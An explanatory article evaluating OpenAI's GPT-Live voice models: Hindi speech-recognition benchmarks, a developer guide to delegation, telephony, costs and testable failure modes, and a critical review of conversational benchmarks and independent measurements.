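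The table gives Hindi error rates from both tests, using the lenient count for the picture descriptions. Sarvam is an Indian AI company, and AI4Bharat is a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

| Developer | Phone conversations | Picture descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | Sarvam Audio: 5.0% | Saaras v3: 13.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 6.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 12.3% |
| AI4Bharat | IndicConformer: 8.2% | IndicConformer: 13.1% |
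| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini Transcribe: 19.6%; GPT-4o Transcribe: 33.9% | Whisper large-v3: 26.4% |

The columns aren't comparable because the recordings and counting rules differ. Within each column, Sarvam and Google are close. Sarvam leads by one point on phone conversations and trails by 0.8 on picture descriptions. One of the researchers who devised the spelling-aware count works at Sarvam, but Pulikodan and colleagues also found the two companies nearly level using their own method.

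Sarvam has a clearer advantage in other languages. In Voice of India, it had the lowest error rate in 13 of 15 languages, though even Sarvam Audio made errors on 18.2% of Telugu words and 18.9% of Malayalam words. These error rates give some idea of the difficulty OpenAI faces if it extends voice beyond Hindi, because good results in one Indian language don't carry over to others.

The human transcribers didn't fully agree with one another, so an error rate of zero was not a realistic target for the systems. When Pulikodan and colleagues scored each person's transcripts against those of the other two, the error rate was 6.63%. The best system's rate was 12.3%, nearly twice that.

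OpenAI's results are poor, but they come from old models. Whisper large-v3 dates from 2023, and the GPT-4o transcription models are from an earlier generation than GPT-Live. The larger GPT-4o model did worse on Hindi than the mini version. The mini version had an error rate of 295.9% on Gujarati. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. Bhogale and colleagues attribute such extreme rates to models failing to detect the language and inventing text.

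More recently, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven live transcription systems on streamed recordings in October and early November. On 20 Hindi clips, the systems' error rates ranged from 2.6% to 34.6%. GPT-Realtime-Whisper, which OpenAI had released in May, had an error rate of 11.8%, compared with 36.0% for Whisper-1, an older OpenAI service included for comparison.

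Twenty clips are too few to separate systems a few points apart, but this gap is 24 points. The clips are also public recordings of people reading aloud, which may raise every system's score. They come from a collection called FLEURS, and Bhogale and colleagues found that models with strong FLEURS scores often did much worse on the researchers' own recordings.

According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s New Model Translates 70+ Languages in Realtime Speech*, the Indian voice-AI company Bolna, an OpenAI customer, also tested GPT-Realtime-Translate, one of OpenAI's newer models. Bolna found that its word error rate in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu was "12.5% lower" than that of any other model it tested. It isn't clear whether this is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If the next-best model's error rate was 20%, GPT-Realtime-Translate's would be 17.5% in the first case and 7.5%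 in the second.

OpenAI has probably become much better at recognising Hindi since its GPT-4o transcription models, but it's unclear how much of that progress reached GPT-Live-1.1.

### Who these averages leave out

According to the 2011 census, 43.63% of people in India speak Hindi or one of its dialects as their first language. That share would be much lower without the dialects. The census counts Bhojpuri as Hindi, for example, but Sarvam Audio's error rate rises from 5.0% on Hindi to 20.9% on Bhojpuri. Gemini 3 Pro, the best system on Bhojpuri, still gets 18.4%. A voice assistant with a low error rate on Hindi can therefore still struggle to understand tens of millions of people whom the census counts as Hindi speakers.

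Short remarks are also harder to recognize. In Voice of India, Amazon's system made errors on 18.74% of words in recordings under two seconds, compared with 10.45% in those longer than five seconds, averaged across languages. Short remarks are common in conversation. If Live asks whether to book the ticket, the user may say only "haan" (yes) or "nahin" (no), with no other words to help Live recognize the answer.

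Noise affects some speech recognition systems far more than others. Pulikodan and colleagues found that IndicConformer's error rate was 3.7 points higher on their noisiest recordings than on their clearest, while Whisper large-v3's was 34.1 points higher. Two systems that seem equally good in an office could therefore perform very differently beside a road in Patna.

### Mixed-language speech

Every system that Pulikodan and colleagues tested had trouble with English words inside Hindi speech. Their transcribers had marked these words and written them in both Latin and Devanagari script, so a system didn't lose points for choosing Devanagari. Google's Chirp 3 got 10.2% of Hindi words and 12.8% of English words wrong, while Shrutam-HindiASR, an open model built for Hindi, got 12.8% and 28.3% wrong. A specialist Hindi model can evidently handle Hindi words well but still struggle with the English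 words that many speakers mix in.

These figures come from natural speech, in which people switched languages freely. In a more artificial test, Mansoor and colleagues joined two recordings in different languages, with a 0.3-second pause between them, and checked whether either language was missing from the transcript. English was one of the two languages in 100 of these joined recordings, and ten of those paired it with Hindi.

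With only English selected, Deepgram's system lost one of the languages in 99% of the recordings, compared with 40% with both languages selected. The setting hardly mattered for OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, which lost one in 7% of the recordings with only English selected and 6% with both.

With both languages selected, Gemini's transcription system wrote the Hindi part in Latin letters in five of the ten English-and-Hindi recordings. Whisper sometimes translated the non-English speech into English, which can be hard to spot because the text looks complete to anyone who didn't hear the original.

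GPT-Live-Transcribe did best on these recordings, but it isn't the voice model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe* lists text as the model's only output, so the model can't hold a spoken conversation. The tables by Mansoor and colleagues shorten its name to "GPT-Live", so readers could easily mistake its result for the voice model's. OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe* gives the model's error rate as 9.60% across nine languages in real-world recordings, with no separate figure for Hindi.

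The joined recordings also differ from the meeting request because they switch languages between sentences, and the speaker changes with the language. "Kal meeting ko thoda postpone kar do please" switches several times within one sentence. A system could keep both halves of every joined recording and still get "postpone kar do" wrong.

OpenAI doesn't say whether setting Live's language to Hindi makes English words harder for it to recognise. People who mix the two languages may want to try Live with and without the Hindi setting before deciding which to keep.

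### Why GPT-Live-1.1 has no Hindi score

None of these tests covers GPT-Live-1.1. Voice of India and the Vaani benchmark came out months before it. Mansoor and colleagues finished on 5 November, two weeks before OpenAI opened the model to developers, and they were testing transcription anyway. OpenAI's announcements for version 1.1 contain no error rates.

A developer could now fill part of this gap. The Vaani recordings are free to use, and OpenAI said in September that GPT-Live-1 supplies transcripts of what the user says. If version 1.1 does the same, anyone with API access could play it the recordings and score the transcripts. The scores would be most useful for apps that pass the transcript to a backing model.

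It would be less informative about the conversation itself. GPT-Live works directly with sound, so it may understand a word that the transcript gets wrong, or the other way round. A person also has to listen to the reply to notice that it was in stiff Hindi, addressed somebody's grandmother as "tu" or had an American accent, because a transcript of the user's speech doesn't include the reply.

### A short test for a Hindi speaker

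The five tasks below take about 15 minutes if the speaker does each one three times. The wording is an example, and speakers should change it to match how they talk at home.

| Task | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Say: "Mujhe kal dhai baje dentist ke paas pahunchna hai. Aadha ghanta lagta hai, toh kab nikalun?" (I have to be at the dentist at half past two tomorrow. It takes half an hour, so when should I leave?) | Says two o'clock or slightly earlier. "Half past one" suggests that Live heard "do" (two) instead of "dhai" (two and a half). |
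| Say: "Boss ko message bhejna hai that I'll be late because the train is stuck. Thoda polite rakhna." (I need to send my boss a message that I'll be late because the train is stuck. Keep it fairly polite.) | Includes the train and the delay, makes the message polite, and discusses it in the same mix of languages. |
| Say: "Nani ko UPI samjhana hai, bolchaal ki Hindi mein batao." (I have to explain UPI, India's instant payment system, to my grandmother. Tell me in everyday Hindi.) | Uses words that a grandmother would use, and doesn't switch between masculine and feminine verbs for itself. |
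| Type: "Aishwarya ne Thiruvananthapuram se ₹1,50,000 ka laptop order kiya." (Aishwarya ordered a laptop for ₹150,000 from Thiruvananthapuram.) Then ask Live to say it aloud. | Pronounces both names recognisably, gives the price in lakhs, and says "laptop" and "order" as an Indian speaker would. Small changes in wording don't matter. |
| Ask in Hindi for five yes-or-no questions about lunch. Answer each with only "haan" or "nahin", then ask for a list of the answers. | Gets all five right. |

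The speaker should keep the same voice throughout and note whether the model is Quip or the full GPT-Live-1.1. The first round should be in a quiet room with the language setting unchanged. The first two tasks are then worth repeating with Hindi selected, and again on a busy street.

A separate score for each task is more useful than a total. Someone using Live to take a shop's phone orders can tolerate bookish Hindi but not a wrong number, while someone practising conversation may care more about natural Hindi. A second listener should judge the accent from a recording without knowing which voice or model it comes from, because people who have just read about new Hindi voices may hear an improvement that isn't there.

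When a task fails, the user can type the same words into a text chat. If the text answer is good, the problem is probably in how Live listens or speaks. If the text answer is just as stiff or also gets the time wrong, a better accent won't fix the problem.

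## Building a voice agent on GPT-Live

Developers can build on GPT-Live-1, which has been in the API since September 2026, or GPT-Live-1.1, which OpenAI added in November. Both cost $0.05 a minute. According to 自由時報, OpenAI introduced a standby mode for both models with the November release. If nobody speaks for a set time, between 5 and 60 seconds, the model pauses but the connection stays open, and the price drops to $0.02 a minute until someone speaks again.

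Developers will probably value 1.1 most for its better handling of letters and digits, since telephone agents constantly deal with order numbers and postcodes. 自由時報 adds that the model keeps its accent and voice more consistent when it changes language. IT之家's *OpenAI开放GPT-Live-1.1 API* (2026) reports similar improvements, again without figures. At equal prices, there is little reason to start a new project on GPT-Live-1. However, OpenAI wrote most of its guides in September and October for that model, so some details may have changed.

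The API has its own voices. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists nine added on 16 October: Nuri, Juni and Flitz in German, Brise and Sillage in French, Harema and Shida in Japanese, Nira in Hindi and Noeul in Korean. None of them is in ChatGPT's menu, so a developer who likes Leher in the app may have to use Nira instead. They came a month before 1.1 reached the API, so it's worth checking that a voice works with 1.1 before designing a product around it.

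### A full-duplex model or a cascade

A restaurant's booking line suits GPT-Live well. Callers interrupt, change the time and talk to people next to them, and it doesn't matter whether the agent says "half past seven" or "seven thirty".

A lender explaining the terms of a loan may need a cascade, where the whole reply exists as text before a voice reads it out, so a program can compare it with the approved wording and block it. With GPT-Live, a developer can check the backing model's answer, but OpenAI trained the voice model to paraphrase what it receives, so the caller hears wording that nobody has checked. A program that reads the live transcript can signal GPT-Live to stop, but the caller may already have heard the mistake. The app could also check the audio before playing it, but that would bring back the delay that full-duplex is supposed to remove.

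Neither design is clearly cheaper. GPT-Live-Transcribe, which could do the first step of a cascade, costs $0.017 a minute on OpenAI's price list, about a third of GPT-Live's price, but the developer also has to pay for a language model and speech synthesis.

OpenAI's turn-based Realtime models are a third option. They can be cheaper for an app with long silences, because OpenAI charges for them by the token (a short piece of text or sound) and normally filters out empty audio. With GPT-Live, developers pay for silence, although standby lowers the rate. But a Realtime model reprocesses the whole conversation for each reply, so later replies cost more.

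OpenAI describes a way for developers to keep an existing text agent and put GPT-Live in front of it. They have to split the agent's old prompt, moving the instructions on conversational style to the voice model and leaving the business rules with the agent.

### Choosing the backing model

OpenAI recommends starting with Responses delegation, its managed arrangement for delegated work. In client delegation, the developer runs the backing model. This takes more work, but it lets the app check or redact a result before the voice model gets it. It also allows several backends. In OpenAI's example, a travel assistant sends flight status questions to an airline's service and itinerary changes to a separate planning agent. An app can't switch between the two arrangements during a session.

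OpenAI suggests Luna for high-volume work such as scheduling and order updates, and Astra for complex customer problems. Its delegation guide recommends a cheaper approach, starting with GPT-6 Luna and using GPT-6 Sol for harder tasks. Developers can also use another company's model. In Pipecat, any supported language model can do the delegated work.

A light model is a sensible default for a restaurant booking line, where most of the work is finding a free table. A more capable model makes more sense for billing disputes, where the agent may have to compare several records with a policy and a wrong answer costs more than the extra tokens.

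Some easy-sounding questions still need a backing model. OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-Live 1*, lists a knowledge cutoff of 31 July 2025. If a caller asks about a shop's new returns policy, GPT-Live-1 won't have the answer unless the developer puts the policy in the prompt or has the model look it up.

### Voice, telephone and transcripts

Developers set the agent's tone and pace in the prompt, but they have to choose the voice before the session starts. LiveKit's software uses a voice called Marin by default and doesn't allow a change during the call. A company that wants a more distinctive voice can describe one and have OpenAI generate it. OpenAI opened this feature to all API customers on 16 October and charges nothing to create the voice. OpenAI also offers custom voices, though developers had to apply to its sales team for them when GPT-Live-1 came out.

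GPT-Live connects to the telephone network through SIP, a standard for carrying calls over the internet, and the developer needs an account with a SIP provider. Since 2 November, every API customer has been able to make outgoing calls this way, so an agent can phone a patient to move an appointment as well as answer incoming calls.

Its screen gives an app a large advantage over a telephone line. The user can type an order number, and the app can send the exact characters to the backing model, whereas a caller has to say "A0042" aloud and may be misheard. A user can also photograph a broken part. GPT-Live doesn't accept images, but the app can send the photo to a backing model that does and return a description. A telephone line, however, doesn't require the customer to install anything.

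GPT-Live-1 supplies transcripts of both sides of the conversation, in fragments with start and end times. An app can use the fragments before the caller has finished, for instance to look up free tables on Thursday while the caller is still describing the party. If the caller then says "or Friday", the app has wasted a search, which matters little. But it should wait for the caller to finish the request before booking anything.

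On a phone call, the developer's server can use a second connection, which OpenAI calls a sideband, to read the transcript and steer the conversation. Since 15 October, GPT-Live-1 has worked with Decisions, an OpenAI service that uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text into short structured answers. While a caller is still talking, an app might use Decisions to judge whether the call is about a booking or a complaint.

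Keyword biasing makes the model more likely to recognise particular words. A pharmacy might supply the names of medicines, and a restaurant the dishes on its menu. The list should probably be short, because biasing the model towards a word like "gnocchi" may also make it detect that word when nobody has said it.

GPT-Live-1 can also mark where turns begin and end, although it doesn't need turns to hold a conversation. This helps developers whose existing software saves or analyses calls one turn at a time. An app that only shows captions doesn't need these markers.

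### One request through the interface

In its launch post, OpenAI shows how to connect GPT-Live-1 to Codex, so that a programmer can ask about a codebase aloud. Suppose the programmer asks how many times the software retries a failed payment. With client delegation, the request goes like this:

1. GPT-Live-1 sends the app an event called `session.delegation.created`. It contains an identifier for the delegation but not the question.
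2. The app finds the question in the transcript it has been saving and adds whatever earlier conversation Codex needs.
3. The app sends this context to Codex and asks for an answer in two short spoken sentences.
4. Codex reads the code. The programmer can keep talking to GPT-Live-1 in the meantime.
5. Codex returns its answer as text, and the app passes it on with the original identifier:

```json
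{
  "type": "session.commentary.append",
  "delegation_id": "item_42",
  "content": "Three times. The limit is in billing.ts."
}
```

6. GPT-Live-1 tells the programmer the answer in its own words.

The event type on the first line of the message tells GPT-Live-1 to speak. If the app had used `session.thinking.append`, the model would have kept the answer as context without announcing it. A third type, `session.instructions.append`, gives the model directions, such as to stop discussing a topic. Each message can hold at most 500 tokens, so an app can't forward a long report in one message.

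The app can also use the silent message to prevent another "let me check". OpenAI's example delays the automatic acknowledgment by 800 milliseconds, and the app cancels it by sending an empty `session.thinking.append` before the delay ends.

The Codex example is safe partly because of two settings. Codex can read the code but not change it, and it never stops to ask for approval. If a developer allowed changes but kept the approval setting, the agent could edit the code without asking, based on a misheard sentence.

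The published code also omits the connection setup and the handling of delegations, which is much of the difficulty. It sends GPT-Live-1 whatever Codex returns. A real app would have to detect that the programmer had since asked about refunds instead, and handle failures in Codex.

With Responses delegation, OpenAI supplies the context and returns the answer, but the app still runs the developer's own functions, such as one that checks a customer's balance. The app has to return the results of all pending function calls and then send `response.create`. Without that message, the backing model never resumes and the caller gets no answer.

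### The cost of 10,000 calls

At $0.05 a minute, the voice layer costs $2,000 for 10,000 four-minute calls. OpenAI charges for silence and time spent waiting for the backing model, so both count toward the four minutes.

The backing model's cost depends on usage. The estimate below assumes three delegations per call, each with one request to the model to choose a tool and another to write the answer. Each request has 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, so the 10,000 calls use 180 million input tokens and 12 million output tokens. The estimate includes no discount for repeated input.

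| Backing model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Backing model, 10,000 calls | With voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $24 | $2,024 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $480 | $2,480 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $2,400 | $4,400 |

OpenAI announced the Luna and Sol prices in September. The Astra price is calculated from OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Sol, which also costs $2 and $10, costs one-fifth as much as Astra. By 19 November OpenAI's developer site had a guide to GPT-6.2, so anyone setting a budget should check for newer models and prices.

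Reasoning could raise these figures a lot. An extra 1,000 reasoning tokens per request, billed as output, would add $30 with Luna, $600 with Sol and $3,000 with Astra. Telephone charges and fees for tools such as web search are extra.

A more expensive model can still save money if it finishes calls sooner. Based on the figures in the table, Sol costs about 4.6 cents more per call than Luna, so it breaks even if it shortens the average call by 55 seconds. Astra costs nearly 24 cents more than Luna, which is more than the voice layer costs for the entire call, so it can't make up the difference by saving time, only by solving problems that Luna gets wrong. OpenAI recommends comparing the cost per successful task, including failed attempts and retries. That seems right, because a customer whose problem isn't solved may call again, which adds the cost of another call.

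Standby saves little money on a busy phone line but more in an app that people leave open, where an idle hour costs about $1.20 in standby instead of $3. Closing the session avoids the charge entirely, but the app then has to save the conversation and restore it later.

Browser apps can also waste money by connecting too early. OpenAI charges for 15 seconds when an app creates a session over WebRTC, the usual connection for a browser, and credits those seconds toward the conversation if one follows. A site that opens a session for every visitor would pay $125 for every 10,000 who never speak.

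### What early customers report

OpenAI's launch post quotes several customers that it selected, all on GPT-Live-1. Tony Stoyanov, co-founder and chief technology officer of a company whose agent talks to patients, said that replacing a cascade had removed 23,000 lines of code and simplified the codebase by 80%. If both figures describe the same code, it shrank from about 29,000 lines to about 6,000.

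This is believable, because a cascade needs a lot of code to coordinate its models and recover from interruptions. But some of that complexity has moved to OpenAI. If GPT-Live misjudges a pause, Stoyanov's engineers can change a prompt, but they can no longer fix the turn-taking code themselves. The number of lines also doesn't measure whether patients get the right appointment.

Yelp uses GPT-Live-1 in Yelp Host, which answers restaurants' calls about reservations and food orders. Alex Levy, Yelp's chief technology officer, reported "meaningful improvements in call handling rates" and said that callers were speaking in fuller sentences. Levy gave no numbers and didn't define a handled call, which could mean one where the caller got a table or just one that didn't go to staff.

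### Failures to test for

A conversation can sound perfect while the agent books the wrong day, so developers need more than a recording of the call to find out what went wrong. OpenAI advises them to track the transcript, the audio actually played and the progress of delegated work separately. The app should also give each action its own number, in addition to the version number it keeps for each request.

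| Failure | How to provoke it | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Stale result | Change Friday to Thursday during a search | The app passes on a result for version 1 after version 2 has begun |
| Misheard account number | Read out numbers with similar-sounding letters, in a noisy room | The number in the lookup differs from the one on the test script |
| Action before confirmation | Hesitate when the agent asks for a yes | The booking starts before the caller's answer |
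| Duplicate action | Cut the connection just after a booking | Two booking records for one request |
| Promise without work | Ask for several lookups in quick succession | The agent says it is checking, but no delegation event follows |
| False success | Make the booking service fail | The agent announces a booking that the service never confirmed |
| Answer nobody heard | Interrupt just as the result arrives | The task is complete, but the app played only part of the answer |
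| Altered detail | Return a result with a condition attached | The condition is in the backing model's text but not in the spoken transcript |

A careful read-back can fail to catch a wrong account number. GPT-Live could read back "B" correctly and the caller could confirm it, while the backing model opens another customer's account because its transcript has "D". It's safer to have the agent read back the number that the backing system is about to use. The tester also needs a script or recording to compare with the logs, because the same wrong number may appear throughout them.

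Full-duplex also makes confirmation harder, because people say "yeah" while they are listening. If the caller murmurs "yeah" while the agent is still reading out "a table for six on Thursday, with a deposit of…", an app that ignores timing could mistake it for consent to pay. The app can use the transcript's timestamps to detect that the "yeah" came before the end of the question, then reject it and ask again. This check should be in the app's own code, because OpenAI leaves permissions and confirmations to the app in both kinds of delegation.

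## Testing whether conversation has improved

A voice model can improve in four ways, which don't always happen together. It can time its speech better by waiting through pauses, replying promptly and stopping when someone interrupts. It can also give more correct answers, finish more tasks, such as changing a flight, or become more pleasant to talk to. Most of OpenAI's October claims for GPT-Live-1.1 are about the last of these.

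Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus scores 98.4% for conversational dynamics, which covers timing and interruptions, on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, just behind StepAudio 3 Realtime at 98.9%. But it comes last of 21 models on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, which ranks models by people's preferences in live conversations. It completes 77.8% of its tasks in the arena, about as many as some models ranked above it, so people seem to dislike something that neither the dynamics score nor the completion rate measures.

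Conversely, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) found that xAI's voice agent completed slightly more customer-service tasks than its rivals but interrupted callers the most.

An average can hide such differences. Artificial Analysis' overall index gives equal weight to spoken reasoning, customer-service tasks, people's preferences and task success, according to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. The index leaves out the timing score, so a model that began interrupting more would lose points only if people liked it less or it failed more tasks. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) recommends reporting a profile of abilities instead of a single score.

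### OpenAI's July comparison with Advanced

For the July launch, OpenAI had people compare its new models with Advanced in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. Participants preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced 75.7% of the time and GPT-Live-1 mini to Advanced 69.2% of the time, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. The comparison also covered turn-taking, interruptions and flow.

These are large margins, and the length of the conversations is a strength, because a habit like laughing at the wrong moment may be charming at first but become irritating after several minutes. But OpenAI didn't report in its launch post how many raters there were or whether they knew which model was which. The raters could probably tell anyway, since only one of the two models can say "mhmm" while the user is speaking. OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1 only against its predecessor, so the results don't show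 how it compares with other companies' models.

OpenAI also tested the models' answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GPT-Live-1 at its High setting scored 84.2% and Advanced scored 45.3%. On BrowseComp, which requires a model to find obscure facts on the web, the scores were 75.2% and 0.7%.

Most of this gain probably comes from the backing model, since Advanced had to answer the questions itself. If OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 with a stronger model without changing the voice model, the GPQA score would probably rise again, but GPT-Live would interrupt people just as often.

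The voice model still has to interpret the question, identify when the backing model is needed and report the answer correctly. A tester could measure how this affects accuracy by giving the backing model the same questions as text. If accuracy were 90% in text and 84% through the voice model, the voice model would have lowered it by six percentage points.

### Full-Duplex-Bench and the problem of timing

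In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. This benchmark has several versions, which test different things.

The first version tests whether a model takes its turn at the right moments. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), it has 353 recordings of people pausing, 119 of people finishing a turn, 200 of interruptions and 55 that test backchannels. The main measure is how often the model takes the turn, which should be rare during a pause and frequent after a finished question. Neither result is very informative on its own, because a model that never spoke would score perfectly on pauses while failing everything else.

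*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) tests how a model responds to four kinds of speech while it is talking: a new request, a short "uh-huh", a remark to another person and distant background speech. The model should usually stop for the first and keep talking through the others. The researchers stream recordings to the model, capture its response and measure how long it takes to stop.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real people who hesitate and correct themselves while asking for something that requires several tools. It tests task completion more than timing. GPT-Realtime passed 60% of the scenarios in the spring, according to the *FDB v3 demo*, and every system had the most trouble when speakers changed their minds mid-sentence.

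OpenAI claims a 30-point difference but doesn't specify which version of the benchmark it used. That is still a large difference, and it fits the change from turn-based to full-duplex conversation. But the benchmark may not help much in evaluating GPT-Live-1.1. Artificial Analysis uses parts of benchmark versions 1 and 1.5, and the leading models there already score close to 99%, so a slightly better model can't score much higher.

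Speak reported that interruptions fell by almost 80% in its language lessons, a setting closer to everyday use. This is a relative figure, so it could mean a fall from ten interruptions per lesson to two, or from one to 0.2. A tutor can also interrupt less just by waiting longer to reply. OpenAI says the model gave learners more time to think, but doesn't say how much longer they waited for a reply once they had finished speaking.

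### Customer-service tasks

OpenAI also claimed in September that GPT-Live-1, paired with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, ranked first on Tau3. Tau3 is τ³-Bench, a collection of tests from the customer-service AI company Sierra that includes a voice part called τ-Voice.

In the original τ-Voice, an agent handles 278 requests to a shop, an airline or a phone company. A language model plays the caller, and software turns its words into speech. In the harder condition, the call is over a phone line with traffic in the background, and the caller may have an accent, cough, interrupt or talk to someone else. The agent passes if the company's records are correct at the end and it has told the caller what it should have. It fails otherwise, however friendly the conversation was.

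At the start of 2026, voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI passed 31–51% of the tasks with clean audio and 26–38% in the harder condition. GPT-5, working in text, passed 85%. By about April, the best voice score had reached 67%, according to Sierra. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 30 October Sierra's leaderboard listed GPT-Live-1 at 84.7% on English tasks.

There has clearly been a lot of progress, but the figures that suggest voice has caught up with text in a year may not be directly comparable. Sierra has revised the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis warns that scores on τ-Voice 2.0 can't be compared with scores on 1.0. GPT-Live-1 also takes the test under different conditions from its rivals, which get the standard caller and only the shared instructions. According to a note in Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of its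 leaderboard, the simulated caller has to respond to GPT-Live-1 in real time, and the voice model gets extra instructions to leave reasoning and tools to the backing model. The extra instructions may help GPT-Live-1, while the rushed caller may make its job harder.

Astra handles much of the task here too, so 84.7% is the pass rate for a pair of models, measured on single attempts. If failures were random, an agent that passed 84.7% of the time would get the same task right three times in a row only about 61% of the time. *DuplexWorld* (2026) therefore also reports the probability that every repeat of a scenario succeeds. Even on single attempts, no system it tested passed more than 67.4% of the time in any of its six simulated worlds, though the paper came out before GPT-Live-1 reached the API.

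### What independent tests found

Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) has the earliest outside measurements. On 9 July, the company's engineers played recorded speech to ChatGPT on an iPhone through an artificial mouth, with 30 trials per condition. GPT-Live-1 kept talking through background speech in all 30 trials, while Advanced stopped in 20 trials and Standard stopped in all 30.

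However, when someone did interrupt, GPT-Live-1 took about 1.4 seconds to stop, half a second longer than Advanced. It also joined in with background voices in 4 of 30 ten-second periods when nobody was talking to it, which the older modes never did.

Agora found that GPT-Live-1 was only 0.2 seconds faster than Advanced at starting a typical reply, but its timing was much more consistent. One in ten of Advanced's replies took more than 2.3 seconds to start. Agora timed replies to their first sound, which may be a progress phrase, so these figures don't measure how long the user waited for an answer. On a poor connection that lost 10% of the outgoing data, GPT-Live-1 slowed by 0.3 seconds and Advanced by 2.4. Agora sells network services for voice apps, which gives it a reason to emphasize connection quality, but it discloses this and describes its method in detail.

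He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, tested GPT-Live-1 through the API on 11 September, with GPT-5.5 as the backing model. They played the same synthetic English speech to seven systems, four of which are in this table:

| System | Timing | Spoken tasks | Consistency in long conversations | Whispering and volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 86% | 68% | 85% | 55% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 70% | 70% | 67% | 35% |
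| Gemini Live (3.1 Flash preview) | 77% | 72% | 88% | 75% |
| A cascade with GPT-4o mini | 49% | 76% | 75% | 40% |

The cascade has the worst timing and the highest score on spoken tasks, but the task scores are too close to rank with only 50 items per system. The cascade's timing was also simulated. A Google model judged many of the answers and wrote the long conversations, which could favour Gemini Live, but the team measured most of the timing from the recordings.

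GPT-Live-1's timing score of 86% is based on when the user would hear the model, after a delay of about 1.5 seconds on the researchers' connection. By the clock that OpenAI's server reports, the model started speaking during 28 of 30 pauses and scored only 56%. The delay pushed most of these early starts past the end of the pause, so they sounded well timed.

If this is right, a faster connection could make GPT-Live-1 interrupt more. The test may have caused part of the problem, because the team had told the model to correct grammar on request, and some of its early remarks were unrequested corrections such as "You don't need a comma". But anyone testing version 1.1 should record the network delay, or they may mistake a change in the connection for a change in the model.

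He, Zhao and colleagues at Tencent tested agents on longer tasks. Each agent received 140 test cases in which a simulated user changed a request while tools were running or interrupted while the agent was reading out results. GPT-Live-1 used GPT-5.6 Terra as its backing model.

| Agent | Drops a cancelled request | Resumes its report after a question | Information left out after interruptions | Time to stop when interrupted |
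|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 40% | 90% | 3.5% | 2.53 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 95% | 0% | 79% | 1.07 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85% | 55% | 23% | 1.69 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 70% | 54.5% | 2.38 s |

GPT-Live-1 was by far the best at resuming after an interruption. If a user interrupts a list of five hotels to ask about parking, it will usually answer and then finish the list. But it was also by far the worst at dropping a request the user had withdrawn. In 12 of 20 cases it still gave the cancelled result, much as the museum caller hears Saturday's closing time after asking about Sunday. Twenty cases is a small sample, but the next-worst agent failed only three.

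Agora and the Tencent team tested GPT-Live-1 with different equipment and in different months, and both found it slow to stop talking. This slowness is therefore one of the July model's better-supported weaknesses, and a good thing to check in GPT-Live-1.1.

### What OpenAI has published about version 1.1

So far OpenAI has only described how GPT-Live-1.1 improves conversation, without giving a preference rate, benchmark score or interruption count.

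The outside results, from Agora, InteractionBench and Joi-Bench-Task, are also all for GPT-Live-1. They can't show that 1.1 is better, but they provide a baseline for comparison.

Each of OpenAI's claims suggests a test:

| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| More natural accents | Which of two recordings of the same sentence native listeners prefer |
| More varied progress phrases | How many different phrases the model uses in 50 searches, and how many announcements it makes in total |
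| Better with letters and digits | How many complete codes are right in the transcript, and how many the model reads back correctly |
| Better at following instructions | How often it leaves out the result of a cancelled request |

The second row needs both counts because a model could use ten different phrases and still talk too much.

The third needs two because hearing a code and saying it are different skills. In *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*, Brückner (2026) gives the example of the model capturing the booking reference AB7K42 correctly but reading it back as AB7K4. In these tests, GPT-Live-1 was competitive with specialist transcription systems on English codes but roughly 9 to 21 points behind them on German ones, so German codes would be a good place to look for an improvement.

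### A fair comparison of versions 1 and 1.1

ChatGPT users can no longer choose GPT-Live-1, so a direct comparison has to be made through the API, where developers can still use both models. The tester should use the same voice, prompt, microphone and connection for both.

The backing model also has to stay the same or, better, be left out of the comparison. With client delegation, the tester's app can return a prepared answer after exactly three seconds, whichever voice model is being tested. Any difference the user notices then comes from the voice model. A separate test with a real backing model can show how well the whole system works.

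Each participant should talk to both versions about the same topic, in random order, without knowing which is which. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts blind comparisons inside people's real conversations, which avoids the stiffness of scripted ones but makes the topics harder to match. Native speakers should judge the accent, because other listeners may not notice a slightly wrong vowel. The tester should decide in advance which question matters most, because if there are five, the answers to one may well favour the new model by chance.

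It also helps to run GPT-Live-1 twice and compare the results. When Brückner repeated parts of the recognition test with identical inputs and settings, the overall scores stayed about the same, but around 20% of the items switched between right and wrong. A tester who ran each version once could easily find a dozen sentences that 1.1 seemed to fix, but might find as many by running version 1 again.

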